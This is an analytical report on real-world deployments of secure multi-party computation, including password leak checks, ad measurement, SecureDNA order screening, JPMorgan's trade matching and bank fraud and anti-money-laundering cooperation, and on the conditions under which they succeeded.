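Microsoft's password check for its Edge browser moves the comparison to the server. According to Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, the browser first gets a keyed hash of its login from the server, which does not see the login. The browser then encrypts this hash with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. For instance, a server given the encrypted forms of 5 and 7 can produce the encrypted form of 12 without learning any of the three numbers. Microsoft's server compares the encrypted hash with about 60,000 records and returns an encrypted yes or no that only the browser can read. The user never receives the records, even in blinded form, but the server must do much more computation. Microsoft now offers the feature on Windows and macOS, where Edge checks saved passwords automatically.

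The website Have I Been Pwned, which predates both, uses a much simpler method. The user's software hashes the password without the username and sends the site the first five hexadecimal characters of the hash. The site returns all leaked-password hashes that start with those characters, and the software looks for a match. The password manager 1Password adopted this check.

| Service | Sent without blinding | What the user gets back |
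|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 extension | 2 bytes of the hash of username and password | Blinded records |
| Chrome | 3 bytes of the hash of the username | Blinded records |
| Edge | 2 bytes of the hash of the username | An encrypted yes or no |
| Have I Been Pwned | 2.5 bytes of the hash of the password | Hashes of leaked passwords |

Have I Been Pwned gives weaker protection to both sides. A five-character hash prefix can take about a million values, so only about one of the million most common passwords will match any given prefix. A dishonest server could therefore often guess a common password, though it would not know whose it was. Users can copy the whole list by requesting every prefix. The site does not try to prevent this, and lets anyone download the full set of hashes.

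Publishing the list lets a company check passwords without querying anyone else, which the cryptographic versions don't allow. The software company GitHub, for example, checked its users' passwords against its own copy. PSI is useful only when the list has to stay hidden too. Google's list pairs passwords with usernames, which makes it more dangerous to publish, but Thomas and colleagues concede that any sophisticated attacker probably has the same data already.

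Password checks therefore fail the counterfactual test in the simple sense, because people could check for leaks before PSI arrived. PSI made the answer more accurate. A service that checks only passwords will warn someone whose password matches a stranger's, and a service that checks only usernames cannot determine whether the leaked password is still in use. With PSI, Google could check the exact pair of username and password. Without it, probably few people would have agreed to send Google their passwords for every other website in readable form.

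Input authenticity is hardly a problem here, because a user who enters a false login gets a useless answer and harms nobody else. Only a thief with a list of guesses gains by entering someone else's login, and the slow hash is meant to stop this.

### Customers in common

Google used the same mathematics in advertising. A company that shows an ad knows who saw it, and a shop knows who bought something and how much they spent. Both want to know how much the people who saw the ad spent, without handing over their lists. *On Deploying Secure Computing Commercially* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol for this, which lets the two firms learn how many customers they share and what those customers spent in total.

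Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy saw the ad, and the shop's records show that Bo spent 40, Cy 25 and Dee 90. Each firm blinds its own names with a secret power, and the other firm then blinds them again with its own. The order of the powers makes no difference, so Bo ends up with the same code on both lists. The shop also attaches each customer's spending, homomorphically encrypted. The ad company finds the two codes on both lists, adds the encrypted amounts next to them, and returns the encrypted total, which the shop decrypts as 65. Because the firms shuffle their lists during the process, neither learns that the shared customers were Bo and Cy.

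*Helping organizations do more without collecting more data* (Google, 2019) announced the release of Private Join and Compute, software of this kind that anyone can use. Ion and colleagues call their method "uniquely positioned" for the task, but they worked for Google, and a shop could also have given its sales records to an outside auditor. The protocol made a difference to shops that would have refused, and it is unclear how many there were.

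A cheater can gain much more from a false input here than in a password check. If the ad company enters Bo and a thousand invented names, the result will be one shared customer who spent 40, which reveals the spending the shop wanted to hide. The shop could refuse to release totals that cover only a few people, but the ad company could then run the calculation twice, with and without Bo, and subtract one total from the other. Even the number of matches can expose someone, according to research at TikTok described in Tiwari's *privacy preserving multi touch attribution at tiktok*.

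The ad company also has a commercial reason to cheat, because it earns money from ads that appear to work. It could make them look better by adding some of the shop's regular customers to the list of people who saw them. Miao, Patel and colleagues later designed a version with malicious security, in *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, but it still could not verify who saw the ad. Under any method, the shop has to take the ad company's word for that unless someone audits the ad company's records.

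### DNA orders and a secret list

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so many suppliers compare orders with a list of hazardous sequences. SecureDNA, which a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, hides both the order and the list during this comparison. Orders can reveal unpublished research, which customers may not want an outside service to see. SecureDNA also argues that adding a new threat to a public list would give potential attackers a blueprint.

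The supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and blinds each piece, much as the password check blinds a login. The main difference is that no single server holds the secret power. SecureDNA uses Shamir's scheme to split it among several key servers. In the earlier example, Google's power of 5 could be split into 2, 6 and 8. These add up to 16, which acts as 5 because the powers repeat every 11 steps. Three servers would raise 18 to these powers and get 2, 8 and 16. The product of these results is 256, which leaves 3, the same answer Google reached alone. The supplier removes its own blinding and sends the result to a database, which checks for a match among hazards blinded with the same key. Researchers with permission to work on a hazard can attach a signed exemption to their order.

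As with passwords, someone who could make enough queries might gradually reconstruct the list of hazards. SecureDNA therefore limits the number of queries and from time to time changes which variants of each hazard are on the list. Slow hashing would be a poor defence because suppliers need to check every piece of every order quickly. Any secret list that outsiders can query, including a set of secret test questions for AI models, needs a defence against this kind of reconstruction.

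A limit on queries works only if the system knows who is sending them. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that SecureDNA's cryptography was sound but that its login procedure never established the supplier's identity, so in some circumstances an attacker could get around the limits. SecureDNA fixed the procedure in version 1.1.0 of its software. The SecureDNA team also told the researchers that it relied on monitoring to catch unusual behaviour, which its main technical description had not mentioned.

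The team's other reply bears on whether SecureDNA needs MPC at all. The team said that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. The exceptions are newly discovered hazards and the choice of variants. Sherman and colleagues consider the list's secrecy important, but point out that a much simpler design would work if the list didn't have to be secret. They had the impression that the team cared most about keeping orders secret, because it wanted suppliers to adopt the system.

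Suppliers can screen orders without MPC. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security keeps a directory of screening tools, several of them commercial. A supplier that runs ordinary software on its own computers shows the order to nobody else, and it has to read the order anyway to make the DNA. MPC becomes useful when the supplier wants an outside service to screen orders against a list that the supplier may not read. This benefit will grow if the list includes more threats that aren't public. For now, SecureDNA's convenience may matter as much to its users as its secrecy. According to Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner*, the biotechnology company has built SecureDNA into its DNA design software so that researchers can check a sequence from the tools menu.

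### Orders in disguise

A buyer of dangerous DNA has a strong reason to evade the screen, but entering a false order would not help, because the supplier makes whatever the order specifies. The buyer would have to disguise the sequence so that the screen missed it and the DNA still worked. Farmers in the Danish auction likewise had to trade on the bids they entered.

SecureDNA's list includes predicted variants of each hazard for this reason. AI tools that design proteins have made the problem harder, because they can propose versions of a protein that look unlike the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools on fragments of such redesigned proteins. Developers had recently updated all four to detect these redesigns. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and the other two improved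 after further upgrades. Horvitz concludes that the tools work but that new approaches are urgently needed, since the design software will keep improving.

Regular tests show how suppliers do on less unusual sequences. Since August 2025, NIST has supplied a monthly set of 1,000 sequences through SecureDNA and two other organisations, as NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* explains. Suppliers label each sequence and return their answers for scoring. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught about 97% of the dangerous sequences, just above the pass mark of 95%. These results cover suppliers in general, not SecureDNA alone, and the suppliers knew they were taking a test.

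NIST has also placed twelve real orders with several suppliers for DNA that contained fragments of viral genomes. In nine cases the supplier asked questions before filling the order, and in three it did not. Those three are hard to interpret, because the supplier may have missed the sequence, judged it safe, or recognised NIST as a trustworthy customer. A tester that suppliers did not recognise would learn more.

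Suppliers can defeat the system more easily than buyers can. A supplier could screen one sequence and make another, or skip screening to save money, and the protocol would not reveal either. Trial orders can reveal both, because they test what the supplier ships.

A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 relies on this kind of outside check. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified, and NIST will test both the suppliers and the services by trying to deceive them. DNA synthesisers in a buyer's own laboratory must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, which ties the screened sequence to the one the machine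 makes. Screening services will also report flagged orders to federal authorities, so customers can expect secrecy only for orders that are not flagged.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a plan from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both their orders and their customers by 2030.

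## Analyses across banks and other competing firms

A bank sees only the payments that enter or leave its own accounts, so criminals move money through several banks to keep any one of them from seeing the whole chain. Banks would like to work together to trace these chains. Answering other questions also requires rivals' data. A lender may want to know how a business customer compares with similar firms elsewhere. Supervisors want to know whether many banks would lose money from the same shock. An investor with a large block of shares to sell wants to find a buyer without announcing the sale.

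Customer lists and trading plans are valuable to competitors, and competition authorities worry about rivals exchanging data. Bank secrecy and data protection law also limit what a bank may disclose about its customers. Many projects have proposed MPC to get around these obstacles, but few have reached regular use.

| Project | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian technology firms | Compare finances | Two live rounds in 2011, then dropped |
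| Prime Match, JPMorgan | Match share trades | Live since September 2021 |
| Danish benchmarking | Compare bank customers | Prototype, run on about 2,500 records |
| Dutch MPC4AML | Trace suspicious payments | Research, with early results on synthetic data |
| German joint venture | Share fraud warnings | In development in November 2026 |

Small and medium-sized Danish firms could also buy electricity through an MPC auction, Energiauktion.dk. Talviste reports that the auction's computing parties ran in Amazon's cloud, so a single company hosted all of them.

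### Comparing finances in Estonia

The Estonian technology association, ITL, wanted more recent figures than those in the government's annual report, which were more than six months old when published. It planned to collect turnover, staff numbers and exports from its members twice a year, and profits and labour costs once a year. The board would remove the companies' names and sort each column separately, so that nobody could recognise a company from its combination of figures. But the board consisted of the heads of competing companies, who would have seen each member's figures before they were anonymised.

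With MPC, the servers sorted the hidden figures and gave the board only the sorted columns. During the second round, Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson asked members whether the explanation of the security measures had made it easier to submit their data (*Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*). Of the twelve that answered, seven said it was the reason they had submitted, and five said they would have done so anyway.

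This is more direct evidence that MPC mattered than the survey of Danish farmers, who were asked only about confidentiality. But this evidence comes from just twelve companies, all willing to take part, and the board later switched to a more open method, which suggests the board did not expect most of its members to leave.

ITL accepted unaudited figures because audits would have delayed the results. A company could therefore have entered false figures, although it had little to gain from misleading an anonymous comparison. A board member could later have compared the sorted columns with companies' published annual reports. That might have exposed a false turnover figure, but it would also have shown which company each true figure belonged to.

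### Benchmarking bank customers

A bank that lends to a struggling business wants to know whether the business is badly run or its whole industry is struggling. The bank may have too few customers of its own for a fair comparison, and other firms' accounts are confidential. The University of Copenhagen's *Confidential benchmarking (COBE)* describes a Danish research project on this problem, whose partners included the Danish Bankers Association and the Danish Shipowners.

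Damgård and colleagues built a prototype that used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity within given limits, to compare bank customers. Suppose three firms produce the same output. The first uses 4 workers and 2 machines, the second uses 2 workers and 4 machines, and the third, the bank's customer, uses 5 of each. An equal mix of the first two firms would need only 3 workers and 3 machines, so the customer could in principle manage with 60% of what it uses. The program searches all possible mixes for the lowest percentage.

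Solving a linear program under MPC is much harder than adding up wages, because a common method starts with one solution and improves it step by step, and each step requires comparing and multiplying hidden numbers. Damgård and colleagues nevertheless ran theirs on about 2,500 records with malicious security, so a server that altered a number during the calculation would have been caught. The Danish auction, the Boston study and Estonia's projects all used the weaker semi-honest security.

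False inputs were still possible. A bank that entered them for its own customer would mostly mislead itself, but false figures in the comparison group could make every customer's score too high or too low.

### Matching trades at JPMorgan

An investor trading a large number of shares can worsen the price it gets, because other traders react to the order. If its bank finds a client who wants the opposite trade, the two can trade with each other without affecting the market price. To find such pairs, banks send clients an axe list, which lists stocks the banks want to trade.

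The list is partly based on clients' recent trades, which give clues about what they will do next. *Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) explains that some clients of the US bank JPMorgan therefore asked it to leave their trades off the list. The bank also made the list less precise, for example by giving only a range for a whole sector. Both measures made matches harder to find.

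Prime Match replaces the list with an MPC protocol. For each stock, the bank and the client enter how many shares they want to trade, or zero if they are not interested. The protocol finds the smaller number, which is the amount they can trade with each other.

Suppose the bank wants to sell 5 blocks of shares and the client wants to buy 6. In binary, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. The first digit that differs decides which number is larger. A simplified version of the comparison works like this:

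1. The bank encrypts each of its digits with homomorphic encryption and sends them to the client.
2. For each position, the client computes an encrypted test number: 1, plus the bank's digit, minus its own digit, plus 3 for every earlier position where the digits differ.
3. The client multiplies each test number by a random number, shuffles the results and returns them.
4. The bank decrypts them and looks for a zero. If there is one, the client's number is larger.

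| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Client (6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier differences | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test number | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A test number is zero only at the first digit where the two numbers differ, and only if the client's digit there is 1. Random multiplication turns the other test numbers, 1 and 5, into meaningless numbers but leaves the zero unchanged, and shuffling hides the zero's position. The bank learns that it can sell all 5 blocks, but not that the client wanted 6.

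A cheating party could encrypt a 7 in place of a binary digit to extract more information. The version of the protocol designed to be secure against malicious parties uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that every encrypted digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits add up to the number the party committed to.

JPMorgan also runs a version in which clients trade with each other and the bank passes messages between them. When several clients take part, the system protects against clients that break the protocol but assumes that the bank follows it. Polychroniadou and colleagues argue that this is enough because clients generally trust the bank, which is highly regulated and would not risk its reputation by cheating. Protection against a dishonest bank would also have to stop it from favouring a large client over a small one. They left that for future research.

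The system takes a few minutes for a typical list and longer for the largest ones. These are the times in production with two clients:

| Stocks | Running time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2 min 17 s |
| 2,000 | 4 min 4 s |
| 5,000 | 21 min 54 s |

This would be far too slow for high-speed trading, but clients often took a few minutes to answer the old axe list. JPMorgan runs the matching every half hour. Like the Boston wage software, the client's program runs in a web browser, because clients did not want to install or maintain anything.

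Banks matched clients' trades long before Prime Match, so the cooperation did not depend on MPC. Prime Match should produce more matches because it lets the bank use its exact list and gives clients less reason to withhold their trades from the bank. The published tests measure the system's speed, not how many more trades it has produced.

A client could enter a false order to find out what the bank or another client wants to trade. But the bank carries out any matched trade, so the client would risk having to buy shares it did not want. The Danish auction had much the same protection against false bids.

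### Following money from bank to bank

One way to trace suspicious payments is to spread risk scores along them. Each bank first scores its own accounts, using signs such as unusual cash deposits. The scores are then updated in rounds. In each round, an account's new score is half its old score plus half the average score of the accounts that paid it, with each account weighted by the amount it sent.

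In this example, each account is at a different bank. Only Anna's bank has noticed anything suspicious. It gives her account a score of 80, which stays fixed because nobody pays her. Ben gets 90% of his money from Anna and the rest from an account with a score of zero. Clara gets all her money from Ben.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 80 | 36 | 0 |
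| After two rounds | 80 | 54 | 18 |
| After three rounds | 80 | 63 | 36 |

Clara's bank now has a reason to look at her account, although she has never dealt with Anna. The bank could not have found that reason alone, because it can see Ben's payment to her but not where Ben got the money.

Homomorphic encryption lets the banks do this without showing each other their scores. They create an encryption key together and split the secret part, so that no bank can decrypt anything alone. Anna's bank sends her encrypted score to Ben's bank. Ben's bank knows how much she paid him, so it can multiply the encrypted score by 90%, halve it and add half of Ben's old encrypted score. It then sends Ben's new score, still encrypted, to Clara's bank for the next round. After the last round, the banks jointly decrypt each score so that only the bank holding the account sees it.

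Each round needs roughly one multiplication per payment link. The receiving bank already knows one of the two numbers being multiplied, so this takes much less computation than multiplying two hidden numbers. But a national payment network has a huge number of links, and every encrypted calculation takes far longer than an ordinary one.

The answer can also reveal more than the banks intended. If they ran only one round, Clara's bank could work out Ben's score exactly by doubling the change in hers, because he is her only payer. More rounds and more payers make this harder. But even from a rough score, one bank can infer that another may suspect its customer, and banks often have a legal duty to keep such suspicions secret.

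The Dutch research organisation TNO worked with two banks, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, on a project called MPC4AML. Van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers, who worked on it at TNO, described it as research into whether MPC could feasibly detect money laundering. ABN AMRO reported good early results, but they came from synthetic data, which are invented records with the same characteristics as real ones. As with the generated data in the VAT tests, these results are weak evidence that the method would catch real criminals, because the researchers have to decide how the invented criminals behave.

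TNO says its work with the two banks since 2017 has gone "from ideas to pilots". Since 2021 the work has continued in a wider research alliance, which included a company already monitoring payments across Dutch banks without MPC.

### Pooling payments without MPC

Five Dutch banks used a shared company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for money laundering in their combined payments. TMNL replaced customers' identities with pseudonyms and monitored only business customers, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* (2024). The banks trusted this company with real data while MPC was still at the research stage.

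The law was a bigger problem than trust. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that a Dutch bill would have let banks share far more data and lifted a ban on outsourcing their transaction monitoring. But the EU was writing an anti-money-laundering regulation with narrower rules on whose payments firms could monitor together. A Dutch government comparison, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, sets out the differences between the bill and the EU regulation.

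| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any EU firm with anti-money-laundering duties |
| Whose payments they may share | All customers', except private individuals' payments under €100 | Those of higher-risk customers, and of customers whose risk is unclear without more information |
| Approval before starting | No formal role for supervisors | Supervisors check the safeguards, in some cases with the privacy authority |

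The EU rules were narrower in only some ways. They allowed firms in different industries to work together and share customer details and suspicious transactions, although sharing suspicious transactions required permission from the national financial intelligence unit.

The Dutch privacy authority had criticised TMNL as a form of mass surveillance. According to Nextens, the finance minister, Steven van Weyenberg, told parliament that the scheme did not meet the new EU rules. In February 2024 the campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU asked the Dutch central bank to act against the five banks, alleging that they were breaking the existing ban on outsourcing. The group complained in *In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB* (2024) that by April the central bank still did not appear to have started on the request. In July the banks decided to wind TMNL down and look for a model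 that would fit the EU law (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

MPC would probably not have saved TMNL in its existing form. It could have kept each bank's records hidden from the company and the other banks, reducing the harm from a leak. But the EU restricted whose payments the banks could analyse together, and with MPC they would still have analysed ordinary customers' payments. Critics could also still have called it mass surveillance, because every customer would still have been given a risk score. The European regulators' draft guidelines on anonymisation make it risky to argue that banks do not "share" data that nobody else can read.

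MPC could be more useful within the EU rules. Banks could use it to work together on higher-risk customers, and because it keeps their data secret, they might find it easier to convince the supervisors who check the safeguards.

### Fraud warnings in Germany and the United States

The most important recent bank project is a German joint company for sharing fraud warnings, which Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and the savings banks' association, DSGV, announced in November 2026. IT Finanzmagazin's *Gegen Finanzkriminalität* (2026) reports that the company's first product will target phishing, romance scams, and investment and shopping fraud. A bank that discovers a fraudulent account will be able to warn the others through a shared platform, and each bank will decide how to respond. The banks will use MPC to compare certain details, a task similar to private set intersection.

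The product was at an advanced stage of development, but the companies gave no launch date. Using MPC has not exempted the banks from legal review. The companies had notified the competition authority on 16 September (*Laufende Fusionskontrollverfahren*, 2026), and observers expected both that authority and the financial supervisor, BaFin, to examine the venture, with data protection as an important question (Colliander, *Rivalerna går samman*, 2026).

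A smaller project, also still in development, is an MPC platform for spotting fraud across banks. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Eurostars-Förderung* (2026), the German company Spotixx and the Dutch company Roseman Labs began two years of publicly funded work on it in October 2026. The companies hope the platform will also reduce false alarms, because a payment that looks odd to one bank may look normal once other banks' data is included.

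The United States has taken a legal route instead. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, protects banks from liability when they voluntarily share certain information about suspected crime. In June 2026 the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, explained what information banks may share to stop scams and said they may share it in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). Two bank regulators endorsed the guidance in July (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*). Most of what banks share under the Act's protection now concerns fraud (Pape, 2026, *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*).

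Singapore's central bank built COSMIC, a platform on which banks share information about money laundering. *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes COSMIC as an example of using a trusted third party. According to Colliander, Sweden's data protection authority concluded in May 2025 that banks would probably need new laws before they could share customer data to fight financial crime.

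These cases suggest that legal permission matters more than cryptography for sharing fraud warnings. Banks can share readable data where the law clearly allows it. MPC is most useful where the law allows a joint analysis but requires the banks to disclose as little as possible. The German venture may be such a case, but no one can tell until it has operated for a while.

### Measuring exposure to a common shock

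Banks also keep their investments secret from each other, which can hide shared risks. If many banks hold the same risky bonds, a fall in the price could hurt them all at once. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed, but did not deploy, a method that uses MPC to calculate statistics about such risks without a trusted third party.

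One of their statistics is a concentration index, which shows whether a few banks hold most of the risk. A standard version adds the squares of the banks' exposures and divides by the square of their total. For exposures of 10, 20 and 70, it is

(100 + 400 + 4,900) / 100² = 0.54.

If the three banks had equal exposures, it would be 0.33. Each bank can square its own number, so the protocol only has to compute two sums, the kind of MPC that takes the least computation.

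However, publishing the two sums would be a mistake. The bank with 10 could subtract its own figures and learn that the other two exposures add up to 90 and their squares to 5,300, so they must be 20 and 70. The banks would have to either keep both sums hidden and reveal only the final index, which requires a division under MPC, or include many more banks.

### What a bank could gain by lying

In most of these projects, at least one participant would have a reason to enter false data. The reason depends on what the banks are computing.

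When banks share fraud warnings, a bank may gain most by reporting nothing, because it would still receive the other banks' warnings while avoiding the work of investigating its own accounts and the embarrassment of admitting that criminals used them. If banks shared risk scores, a bank could give a valuable customer a low score to keep other banks from suspecting the customer's payments. If lenders shared credit data, a bank could make a failing borrower look healthy in the hope that a rival would take over the loan, or it might make a good borrower look risky to keep rivals away. In a joint calculation of common risks, a bank close to trouble, whose figure would matter most, would want to understate its exposure.

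Banks could catch some of these lies by comparing records. A payment between two banks appears in both sets of books, just as a sale appeared in both firms' declarations in the Estonian VAT prototype. If one bank left the payment out, the other's records would still show it. But comparing records can't check a bank's suspicions about its own customer or its estimate of whether a borrower will repay, because these appear only in that bank's books.

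Audited accounts could help check a bank's exposures, but they are slow to produce, and a year-end total may not show how much the bank would lose from a particular shock in March. An auditor could more easily check a benchmarking figure such as turnover, because it normally appears in the accounts.

Supervisors are better placed, because they can inspect a bank's internal records and punish it for false reports. To check an MPC calculation, they would need to know what data the bank had entered, which the protocol hides. The bank could solve this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to that data, which would keep the data secret but prevent the bank from changing it later. During an inspection, a supervisor could open the commitment and compare the data with the bank's books, and the bank would have to explain any difference.

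A supervisor with those powers could often collect the figures and do the calculation itself. MPC would then add little for a single national supervisor, but it could still help banks that wanted to compare themselves with rivals, or supervisors in several countries that could not show each other their banks' data.

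## The conditions under which these projects worked

Six of the seven projects in this table processed real data, and four ran for years. In the last column, which applies the counterfactual test, the evidence counts as strong if the parties had refused to pool their data, or the law had barred them from doing so, before anyone offered them MPC.

| Project | Obstacle | Function | Computing parties | Security | Gain from a false input | Legal basis | Outcome | Evidence that MPC mattered |
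|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITL members' finances | Board members were competitors | Sorting | Three member firms | Semi-honest | Little | Voluntary | Two rounds, then dropped | Mixed |
| Danish auction | Farmers hid bids from Danisco | Clearing price | Danisco, growers, researchers | Semi-honest | Usually a loss | Danisco's agreement with growers | Ran until 2015 | Weak |
| Boston pay study | Nobody accepted liability | Sums | University, council | Semi-honest | Little | Voluntary pledge | Running since 2015 | Fairly strong |
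| Estonian students | Tax secrecy | Linking, averages | Two state bodies, Cybernetica | Semi-honest | Nothing | Regulator's letter, contracts | One study | Strong for accurate figures |
| Estonian VAT | Firms feared leaks | Comparing invoices | Tax board, traders, registers centre (planned) | Semi-honest | Lower tax | Tax law | Not adopted | None |
| Google password check | Neither side could show its logins | Matching | Browser, Google | Semi-honest | Almost nothing | User's choice | Running since 2019 | Moderate |
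| Prime Match | Clients hid their trades | Smaller of two orders | Bank, clients | Malicious (clients) | Clues, at the risk of an unwanted trade | Client relationship | Running since 2021 | Weak |

These projects seem typical of real deployments. *CRYPTDough* (Faisal, Lanz and colleagues, 2026), citing Berkeley's catalogue of deployments, says that they are few and consist mainly of simple data processing, statistics, sums and basic machine learning. It also says that projects between organisations may need malicious security, but four of the projects above joined several organisations and ran without it.

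### Necessary and merely helpful conditions

A condition is not necessary if any of the seven projects worked without it. If a project failed because it lacked a condition, that suggests the condition is necessary, but seven cases cannot prove it.

| Condition | Does it look necessary? | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality was the real obstacle | Yes | The tax board dropped MPC once the law gave it readable invoices |
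| Participants wanted a correct answer | No, but it helps | Danish farmers only wanted a good trade |
| Inputs were binding, already recorded or not worth falsifying | Yes, for a reliable result | In Google's ad measurement, shops must trust the ad company's list |
| The function was simple | No, but it helps | The students study needed 16 days of computing |
| The computing parties could read the function | Yes, so far | VAT analysts objected to showing their rules |
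| The result revealed little | No, if participants accept what it reveals | The Danish auction showed who had traded |
| The computing parties had reasons not to collude | Yes for secrecy, no for cooperation | One person administered all three ITL servers |
| Law or contract accepted the arrangement | Yes | The students study could not start without the tax board's approval |
| Somebody paid for the engineering | Yes | Research funds or a large company paid in every case |
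| Somebody paid for explanation | Only if participants must approve the method | Password Checkup users needed no lessons in cryptography |

#### A real obstacle

A simpler method than MPC will usually do unless confidentiality is what stops the parties from sharing data. UaESMC's *Requirements specification based on the interviews* (2012) records this view among potential users of MPC. It draws on interviews with 24 specialists in six countries, 15 of them in Estonia. A representative of Nord Pool Spot, which runs electricity markets, said that clients already trusted the company as a neutral party. A representative of the Estonian Dairy Association said that dairies already had all the information about each other that they wanted and were allowed to have. Competition law restricted the rest, and MPC does not lift such a restriction.

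Ágnes Kiss, who builds MPC systems for German municipalities, said that privacy concerns and GDPR compliance were bigger barriers there than a lack of trust between the parties. She was one of 28 researchers and practitioners at a 2025 seminar that Blanton and Kamm report on in *Building Privacy-Preserving Technologies of Societal Impact*.

The seminar's participants also thought that MPC tends to work when several parties hold data and all agree that nobody should keep all of it in one place. They thought it fits less well when one party computes and many others want to verify the result, and suggested that other technology might suit that case better.

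#### True inputs

In every project in the table that ran, something outside the protocol gave reason to expect true data. Bids and share orders bound the people who made them, the Estonian tax and education records already existed, and the other participants had little to gain by lying. Only the VAT system would have taken data from parties with a strong reason to lie. Its designers counted on buyers and sellers having opposite interests, but they never tested this on real declarations.

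Google's ad measurement is the closest to an exception, because the ad company has a reason to pad its list. Shops face that problem with or without MPC, so the example shows only that firms sometimes use results they cannot fully trust.

MPC can make false data harder to find. An interviewee from Estonia's statistics office told UaESMC's researchers that such offices need to see the data to guarantee their quality. But the Boston team said at a 2018 webinar that any check that can be written as a program can also run under MPC, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018). Such checks can spot a salary of zero or a total that does not match its parts, but they cannot catch an error if the only proof of it is a payroll that nobody has entered.

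#### An open function and an acceptable result

Companies can also have reason to hide their questions, as the VAT analysts did. For *It is not (only) about privacy*, Agahari, Ofe and de Reuver (2022) interviewed 23 experts and practitioners about a hypothetical marketplace where carmakers would sell statistics computed under MPC. One interviewee pointed out that a parts supplier would have to specify how to combine the data, which could reveal its own know-how.

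The Boston team saw the same feature as an advantage. Because the organisers have to fix the calculation in advance, participants can see it and decide whether to take part. Both views are right, since an open calculation protects the people who supply the data but reveals the question being asked. It therefore suits projects in which the question is not a secret.

Participants also have to accept what the answer reveals, because MPC does not limit that. Danish farmers, for example, accepted that Danisco would learn what they had traded. Most of the people Agahari and colleagues interviewed thought that carmakers would share only generic data and that MPC was unlikely to change this. In a study by Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues (2022), private computation made participants more willing to accept data sharing, but their attitudes depended mainly on the purpose of the sharing.

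#### Hosts with reasons not to collude

ITL's members sent their figures even though one administrator could have reconstructed them. To start cooperating, participants only need to believe that the computing parties will not collude, but whether the data are actually safe depends on the hosts' incentives.

Bestavros and colleagues argue that the usual models leave out one of these incentives because they cover only a single run of a protocol. An organisation that expects to run many rounds has a reputation to protect, and so has a reason to behave better, as players do in a repeated game. This argument fits the Boston council, which needs employers to come back. It fits the students study less well, because that study ran only once and relied more on contracts and on hosts that had little use for the data.

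Suitable hosts can be hard to find. A biomedical researcher told UaESMC's interviewers in 2012 that Estonia might not have three organisations that could run MPC, and that there was no way to start cooperating. The students study did find three, but two were state bodies.

#### Permission and money

A US bill on student records shows that MPC can do little without legal permission. In 2008 Congress banned a federal database of individual students because of privacy concerns. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an exception so that applicants could compare how graduates of different colleges fared. The 2017 version of the bill required the government to use MPC or something equally protective. Wyden's adviser Laura Bernsten said in February 2018 that opposition from privacy and civil liberties groups had helped block such a database, and that the debate was continuing. MPC gave the bill's supporters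 a new argument for the exception, but they still had to change the law.

Existing law may also have no category for what MPC produces. A Swedish specialist on tax offices told UaESMC's researchers that the tax office could hand over data or refuse, but that the law made no provision for revealing only that someone's income exceeds a certain amount.

Pilots are easier to fund than permanent systems. Dan Bogdanov of Cybernetica told the 2025 seminar that the EU and the US had each invested more than 300 million euros or dollars in privacy technology. He thought the harder tasks were persuading a customer to choose MPC, keeping cryptographic software working for years, and funding the several organisations that run it.

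Andrei Lapets of the Boston team said that the biggest cost of bringing MPC into government is changing how people work, which any new system would require. Slow protocols do limit adoption, as De Viti and colleagues say, but of the projects in the table, only the VAT system faced serious objections to its running time.

### Secrecy, liability and bargaining

Accounts of MPC often treat three benefits as one. MPC keeps data secret from someone who might misuse it, spares organisations the liability of holding it, and can end bargaining over who may see what. The distinction matters because each benefit has different substitutes.

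Secrecy mattered most to the Danish farmers, JPMorgan's clients and people checking their passwords. Each feared that a particular party would learn their data. A contract or an insurance policy would not have prevented that, although a trusted third party might have.

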